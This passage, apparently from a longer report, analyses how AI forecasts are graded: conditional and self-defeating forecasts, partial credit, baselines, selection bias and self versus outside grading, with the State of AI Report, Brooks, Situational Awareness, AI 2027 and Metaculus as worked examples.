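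The tournament also asked participants to predict each other's views, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, which gave an advantage to participants whose own estimates were near the middle. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the others were, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

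Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such scores a "silver standard" and warn that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They recommend pairing each slow question about the world with a question about other forecasters' answers. The score can then expose careless or erratic forecasts before the slow questions resolve, but it should stay separate from grades for accuracy.

### Conditional forecasts

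Many questions policymakers care about are conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments pause AI development. A grader can score the answer only if the pause happens, so conditional questions shrink an already small sample. The answers are also easy to misread. *Reciprocal Scoring* gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

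The same thing could happen with a pause. In this invented example, a pause halves the risk whether or not there have been alarming incidents with AI.

| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming incidents | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| No alarming incidents | 80% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

Most pauses happen after alarming incidents, so the overall risk is about 7.8% given a pause and about 3.7% given no pause. Both forecasts are correct, but a reader who compared them would conclude that pausing doubles the risk.

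To avoid this, researchers can ask forecasters what would happen if governments imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked superforecasters this about 13 American policies on COVID-19. But a policy that nobody adopts on the day of the forecast has no outcome to check, so they had to score the answers against those of other forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters more directly in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Nobody yet knows how well skill in the game carries over to real policy.

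### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of disaster can persuade people to prevent it, and the forecast is then scored as a miss even though it was useful. A forecast of rapid progress can also attract money and rivals that help bring the progress about. Forecasters usually handle the first problem by making their forecasts conditional. When Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project forecast on 10 November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, they assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they urged companies to pause or slow down.

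On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, a defender of the forecast could quote him and say the forecast's condition was not met.

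The forecasters' own estimates weaken that excuse. The day after the announcement, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not an independent check. On these estimates, the announced measures might excuse a superhuman AI researcher that arrives in mid-January 2028, but not one that arrives that summer.

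There is also little sign that the forecast caused the delay. Amodei had called for slower development in September, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Lifland and colleagues could therefore have allowed for it when they published their forecast two weeks later. Tech Trenches also complains that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one, so they can't confirm how long the delay lasts. The delay is therefore a poor basis for voiding a forecast about Anthropic, because only Anthropic can check it.

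Zvi used an even looser condition. He wrote that he would be surprised to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". Read literally, that condition has already failed because of Anthropic's six weeks.

A better entry would define the slowdown and include a second forecast that no slowdown can void. The probabilities and thresholds below are invented.

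| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | 60% that a superhuman AI researcher arrives by 31 December 2027 if there is no substantial slowdown |
| Unconditional forecast | 50% that it arrives by then, whatever happens |
| Substantial slowdown | A law or signed agreement stops the three leading companies from training more capable models for at least 90 days |
| Evidence | The published text and an outside auditor's confirmation; a company's own announcement is not enough |
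| Smaller slowdowns | The forecaster may publish an estimated delay within 30 days of the announcement; the grader prints it beside the result but keeps the deadline |
| If the condition fails | Void the conditional forecast, even if the AI arrives on time, and score the unconditional one |

The two forecasts have to be consistent. If the forecaster gives a substantial slowdown a 20% chance, and gives the AI a 10% chance of arriving on time despite one, the unconditional forecast should be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. A forecaster who expects to persuade people has to include that effect in the 20%. Someone who thinks a slowdown is likely can't present the 60%, which assumes no substantial slowdown, as the overall chance that the AI will arrive on time.

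Record-keepers should also publish how many of each forecaster's entries they have voided, because a forecaster whose conditions fail half the time gives readers little they can use.

An actual slowdown would leave the conditional forecast untested, but forecasters can still give graders something to score by recording what they expect to see before it happens. For example, Lifland and colleagues could state how much AI will be speeding up research at Anthropic by March 2027. If a treaty stopped training that June, graders could still score the March figure, and forecasters could not blame the treaty for a large error.

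## Public scorecards compared: which forecasts are chosen, who grades them, and how partial credit works

Several people and organisations already grade AI forecasts that settle within a few years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is a veteran roboticist's eighth yearly review of the predictions he made on 1 January 2018 about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He has promised to continue the reviews until 2050. Other graders pick claims from someone else's work. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) covers Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, and an independent tracker follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario.

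| Scorecard | Forecasts chosen | Grader | Grades | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | All its own, about ten a year | Its authors | Hit, partial, miss | None |
| Brooks | All his own from 2018 | Brooks | Accurate, too pessimistic, too optimistic, "hemming and hawing" | Informally, the mood of 2018 |
| Two-year scorecard | Eight claims from one essay | One outsider, helped by AI | On track, wrong, open, pending | None |
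| AI 2027 tracker | 53 claims from one scenario | One outsider, helped by AI agents | Six levels, from "confirmed" to "not yet testable" | None |
| AI Forecast Ledger | The 12 "loudest" public claims | The ledger, with two AI models as a check | Hit, missed, on track, pending | None |
| Metaculus, 2023 review | Every settled AI question on the site | Metaculus | Numerical scores | Always 50%, or an even spread |

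Only Metaculus used a numerical baseline, so the other five can't show whether their forecasters had any skill.

### Partial credit in the State of AI Report

By its 2026 edition, the State of AI Report had graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partials. The two rates were closer for forecasts made up to 2024, at 53% and 59%. The ten forecasts from 2025 produced two hits and five partials, or 20% and 45%. Either the forecasts got worse or the graders became more willing to award partials.

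A forecast gets a partial grade if it was right about direction but failed a specific condition. The event may have been larger or smaller than predicted, which is a scale error, or a different actor may have brought about the trend, which is usually a mechanism error. Both errors earn half a point, but State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a one-line reason for nearly every grade, so readers can tell them apart.

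| Forecast and year | Published grade | Direction | Scale or timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Google quantum computing breakthrough triggers at least five start-ups in quantum machine learning (2019) | Partial | Right | About four start-ups | Ungraded, as nothing shows why they formed |
| Nvidia announces a strategic relationship with an organisation focused on AGI (2022) | Partial | Right | Too low, as it invested in several | None stated |
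| An AI-driven cyberattack triggers an emergency UN or NATO debate (2025) | Partial | Right | The UN Security Council took up AI risks, but apparently not in an emergency debate | Wrong on present evidence, as no attack is known to have prompted it |
| Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms becomes part of the US-China trade war (2018) | Miss | Right | Up to three years late | None stated |

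The quantum forecast, which was nearly right about a number, got the same grade as the cyberattack forecast, which was wrong about the cause. The forecast about Nvidia lost half a point because the company did more than the editors predicted.

The editors don't always follow their own definition. They say the forecast about Apple's research got the trend right but the company wrong, which should earn a partial, yet they marked it a miss. Two forecasts from 2023 hadn't come true when the editors graded them. They gave the one about an election investigation a partial because there was "still time", but marked the one about a $1 billion training run a miss, even though they suggested giving it another year.

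Some hits look generous:

- The editors predicted in 2021 that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's MaxViT reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, so it missed both conditions.
- They predicted that AI agents using a certain design would surpass people in rich game environments. The stated reason for the hit is that two projects made "progress in this direction".
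- They predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of a major American chart or Spotify's top hits. The evidence is a song that had "already" done so and another that reached number 27 in Germany.
- They predicted that a large AI company would buy a maker of chips for running AI models. A note says that the 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds", despite the report's rule against editing predictions.

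If a stricter grader changed these four hits to partials, the Nvidia partial to a hit and the Apple miss to a partial, the record would be 30 hits, 17 partials and 22 misses. The strict rate would fall to 43%, but the half-credit rate would fall only from 57% to 56%. Readers can therefore trust the half-credit rate more than any single grade.

A forecast can also count as a hit when its mechanism is doubtful. In 2022 the editors predicted that dedicated alignment organisations would receive over $100 million as more people became aware of the risks of AI. The scorecard cites Anthropic raising up to $4 billion in September 2023, while State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) cites the $450 million it raised in May 2023. Either sum passes the threshold. But Anthropic also sells AI models, so its investors may have wanted profits more than safety, and a grader could reasonably deny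 that it is a dedicated alignment organisation.

Half credit also changes what a compound forecast means. Suppose someone predicts that two independent events will both happen, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 10% chance. The whole forecast has a 9% chance of being right, but with half credit for one event out of two, its expected score is 50%. The forecaster would average the same score by listing the events separately, which is better because readers can then see which one failed.

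The report rejects a coin flip as its baseline because most of its forecasts concern unusual events. The objection is fair, but the editors offer no alternative, and at least four of their forecasts predicted that little would change: Nvidia's rivals would make no dent in its position, AI governance would remain mostly voluntary, self-driving cars would stay in development, and deep learning would keep its dominance. These earned three hits and a partial, and simply predicting "no change" would have scored as well on them. Marcus's scorecard has the same problem. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" forecasts for 2025 as correct. His 94% can't be compared with the report's 57% unless we know how likely each event seemed beforehand. His first forecast for 2026 was that AGI would not arrive that year, and he doubted that many people would publicly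 disagree.

### A sceptic's record since 2018

Readers in 2018 thought Brooks was very pessimistic, but he now thinks he was "a little too optimistic" overall. He has kept the original wording of his forecasts, which take three forms: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, and "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

Some of these forms are easier to get right than others. A forecast that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is correct if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. This tests whether Brooks was right to doubt people who promised the event sooner, but not how much later the event will come, which a "by" forecast does test. Brooks expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. The first part is right, but the second is a miss because both companies in the business have paused their flights.

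In mid-2026 Brooks dropped the long tables from his yearly reviews. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he also settled seven forecasts before their dates, leaving 19 open. Some of these early judgments are safe. He had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the largest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading operator, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would need to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. Still, he could have waited 18 months to settle the forecasts without losing anything.

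He originally counted only taxis that needed no human help, but now also counts services in which remote staff intervene. This relaxed definition makes the 50-city forecast easier to prove wrong. His category "hemming and hawing", by contrast, favors him. It covers technology that seems to have arrived on a schedule he thought too fast but isn't what its makers promised, and he wants credit for having doubted them. In 2018 he said that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo has probably already proved that wrong under the relaxed definition, and a consistent grader would apply the same definition to both forecasts.

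Brooks also claims a hit for predicting that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models fit the dates, though he admits he did not foresee them. But they are a product of deep learning, so a strict grader would credit only the timing.

### Do graders of "Situational Awareness" disagree about facts or meaning?

Aschenbrenner's essay has been graded at least five times. Harris (2026) published *How did Leopold do?* in March 2026, and Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, covers evidence up to that May. Both found the forecasts about technology and infrastructure largely on course, as did an audit by Nathan Delisle in 2025. The two-year scorecard, from June 2026, reached the same result. Its only "wrong" grade is for the claim that open models, which anyone can download, would fade.

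The grader's evidence is that the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, at a fraction of the price. But "fades" seems to be the grader's paraphrase. Aschenbrenner wrote in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's first chapter, that open source would "have a much harder time competing". *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* quotes another passage, in which he expected "far more divergence" between the proprietary frontier and open models.

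A commenter on the two-year scorecard agreed that this was a miss but disputed that it was a clear one, because open models were still far behind and investors evidently believed in a proprietary lead. The grader replied that fading and lacking a lasting advantage are different claims, but conceded that the margin was not huge. The grader had also considered a narrower reading, that the very best models would stay proprietary, which has come true. They chose the broader reading because the essay's advice to lock down AI companies depends on it.

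Some of the dispute is factual. The essay on scenario models cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models were about a year behind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the gap was shrinking, though its size varied with the task. Commenters also disagree over how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. These companies have far less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. That makes it more likely that the Chinese companies learn from the leaders somehow, but it doesn't show whether they do so through distillation or by reading published papers.

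Most of the disagreement is about meaning, though, because different readers could count a six-month gap as "fading", "competing" or "no lasting advantage". "Far more divergence" is the easiest of Aschenbrenner's phrases to grade, since it predicts the gap will widen. The gap seems to have narrowed, so this is a direction error. The question of whether the leaders have a lasting advantage should stay open.

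Graders also label the mechanism differently. Dubach argues that Aschenbrenner correctly expected AI capabilities to spread to China but was wrong about how, because Chinese companies used papers and reverse engineering rather than stolen models. In a comment on Harris's grading, the maker of the two-year scorecard wondered whether the verdict on open models should be "right mechanism, wrong conclusion". Both labels can be correct because they concern different claims, the first about theft and the second about the value of secrets.

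| Claim in the essay | How graders differ | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI will outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | "On track", or true of exams but otherwise ambiguous | Meaning of "outpace" |
| The US government will start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | "Open", or mostly unfulfilled so far | Whether to judge before the deadline |
| Alignment is hard but solvable | His warnings came true, or his optimism aged badly | Graders chose different claims |
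| AI will bring in $100 billion a year by about mid-2026 | Behind, at a rate of $60 billion or about $45 billion | Facts, then whose revenue counts |

The second view on graduates comes from AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025). The review also asks what would happen if AI improved as much as the essay predicted, but only through "unhobbling", Aschenbrenner's word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step. He listed unhobbling as one of three drivers, alongside computing power and better algorithms, so in that case he would have named the right cause but given it too little weight.

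The verdicts on revenue were soon out of date, because the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion a year by July 2026. Aschenbrenner was almost exactly on time if he meant the whole industry, but if he meant a single company, even Anthropic was still well short. The two-year scorecard describes revenue as behind but leaves it out of the eight graded claims, so its tally includes neither the apparent miss nor the recovery.

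These gradings also aren't independent of each other. Claude did most of the analysis for Harris, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. The two-year scorecard draws on both Harris and Delisle, and its maker also used Claude to gather evidence.

### The AI 2027 tracker and a ledger of loud claims

The independent AI 2027 tracker relies on AI even more. Agents gather evidence and draft updates every week, and the tracker's author approves every status change. In a 2026 snapshot, 14 predictions were confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The author combines the first three groups to get 27 of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the emerging and untestable predictions would raise this to 87%, while counting only the confirmed predictions of the 53 would lower it to 26%.

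The tracker has no status for a failed prediction, so the lowest grade for a missed deadline, such as the scenario's for SWE-bench Verified, is "behind". This suits someone who wants to know how far the scenario's events have progressed, which is what the scenario's authors measure in their own grading.

The tracker's author sees a pattern in which security risks arrive before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before a fictional model does so in the scenario. If the pattern holds, the scenario has a mechanism error, because it overestimates how capable an AI must be before it becomes dangerous. The evidence is thin, since only three predictions are ahead of schedule.

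AI Forecast Ledger grades more bluntly. Three of its five settled cases are the Olympiad, radiologist and code forecasts. The other two, both misses, are Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Entries link to archived evidence and log every change. The log for Hinton's entry shows that the ledger withdrew its first grade after a day and restored a verdict a week later.

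Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check grades blind, and the ledger reports when they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence when most forecasts fail, because two graders who each marked 80% of claims as missed at random would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Grok would be a poor choice to check the entry on Musk because his company makes it.

### Metaculus's AI questions, and what followed

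A 2023 outside analysis found that the Metaculus community's forecasts on AI questions had a Brier score of 0.237, which it described as near chance. Metaculus replied that the analysis had used only a small subset of the questions. Over all 64 settled yes-or-no questions, the community scored 0.207, and the site's weighted forecast, which gives more influence to people with good records, scored 0.182. On 88 questions about quantities, the community's continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the allowed range.

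The even spread is a very weak baseline, since anyone who can extend a trend should beat it. Metaculus found by simulation that a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So the result is not evidence of poor calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish good calibration.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. In June 2023, it graded the 69 that had settled (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of research papers, but these errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no bias overall. Open Philanthropy cautions that some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that do little AI work.

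About 70% of these forecasts scored better than an even spread of probability, but they did worse than Metaculus forecasts of quantities in general, despite the prize money. Those that were too high were often far too high. The outcome fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

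Later forecasters repeated only part of this pattern. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 overestimated progress on one major benchmark and most clearly underestimated revenue.

### Which forecasts reach a scorecard

Selection begins before anyone publishes a forecast. In 2018 Brooks nearly predicted when the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he had no expertise there. That was wise, but it means his record measures his judgement only in fields he thought he understood.

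Graders then favour concrete claims. The maker of the two-year scorecard admits that this biases any scorecard towards numerical claims and away from strategic ones that may matter more. None of the eight graded claims is about alignment, although Dubach thinks the essay's optimism about it has aged worst. Readers worried about AI safety can therefore use the scorecard to judge Aschenbrenner's predictions about investment, but not his optimism about alignment.

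Collecting famous claims creates a different bias. People repeat extreme forecasts more than moderate ones, so a ledger of famous claims will probably contain more failures than a random sample would. Forecasts with short deadlines are also settled first. The ledger's open claims include Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away. Such a forecast could be proved wrong at any time but can't be proved right for years, so early totals contain the failures of optimists who set short deadlines and few successes by sceptics.

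Scorecards can also omit old forecasts. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025* (2025) reviews only "some of" the research firm's hits and misses. A hypothetical firm that got half of its 20 forecasts right could discuss all ten hits but only three misses, and appear to be right 77% of the time. AI Futures Project had a better reason for dropping expired predictions from its pace calculation.

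Sometimes a publisher withdraws the grades instead. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, Habib (2026) criticised companies that show off their hits and quietly drop their misses. He published scores for 32 forecasts by his company's AI, then withdrew the scores in October 2026 after an audit found scoring errors. He handled this well by leaving the withdrawal notice on the page. Every scorecard could similarly protect its readers by stating how many forecasts it has entered, settled, voided and retired.

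### Who should do the grading?

Forecasters who grade themselves know what they meant, and few outsiders will check ten obscure predictions every year for eight years. Without self-grading, most of the State of AI Report's and Brooks's records would not exist. Self-graders may also have better data, as Metaculus did when it corrected an analysis that covered only some of its questions.

But forecasters who grade themselves want to do well, which can tempt them to be generous. Why Try AI's *AI predictions 2025* (2025) forecast a major film with scenes made entirely by text-to-video AI. Its writer found none but graded the forecast "mixed" because the direction was right, joking that nobody else would. The State of AI Report's four generous hits suggest the same temptation, but it graded the Apple and Nvidia forecasts harshly, so the errors don't all favor the forecaster.

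Outside graders' reputations don't depend on the original forecast, but they have interests too. The maker of the two-year scorecard acknowledges running a website that benefits from attention, and the AI 2027 tracker's author hopes to create a sense of urgency. Outside graders are also more likely to replace a forecaster's words with their own, as happened with "fades".

Readers can correct either kind of grader in the comments. When one pointed out that Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, Harris agreed that the rating seemed harsh and softened the wording. At Metaculus, a reader noted the conflict of interest and asked for the data and code. The staff pointed to a public data feed and offered to share the code, though it was untidy and part of a larger project.

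Forecasters can easily get a second opinion from AI graders. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Taylor-Watt lists his own marks beside those from ChatGPT and Claude. The two models gave 7 and 8 out of 10 to a forecast that AI images would easily keep characters consistent. But models may give similar marks because they were trained similarly, and an AI that sees the forecaster's own grade first may simply endorse it.

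In the most defensible arrangement, the forecaster writes the resolution criteria in advance, and an outsider grades the original words without seeing the forecaster's own verdict. The outsider marks direction, scale and mechanism separately, and the scorecard shows both verdicts wherever they differ. For the 2021 image-recognition forecast, the editors' "hit" would appear beside an outsider's note that accuracy was 1.35 points short and the model was twice the promised size.
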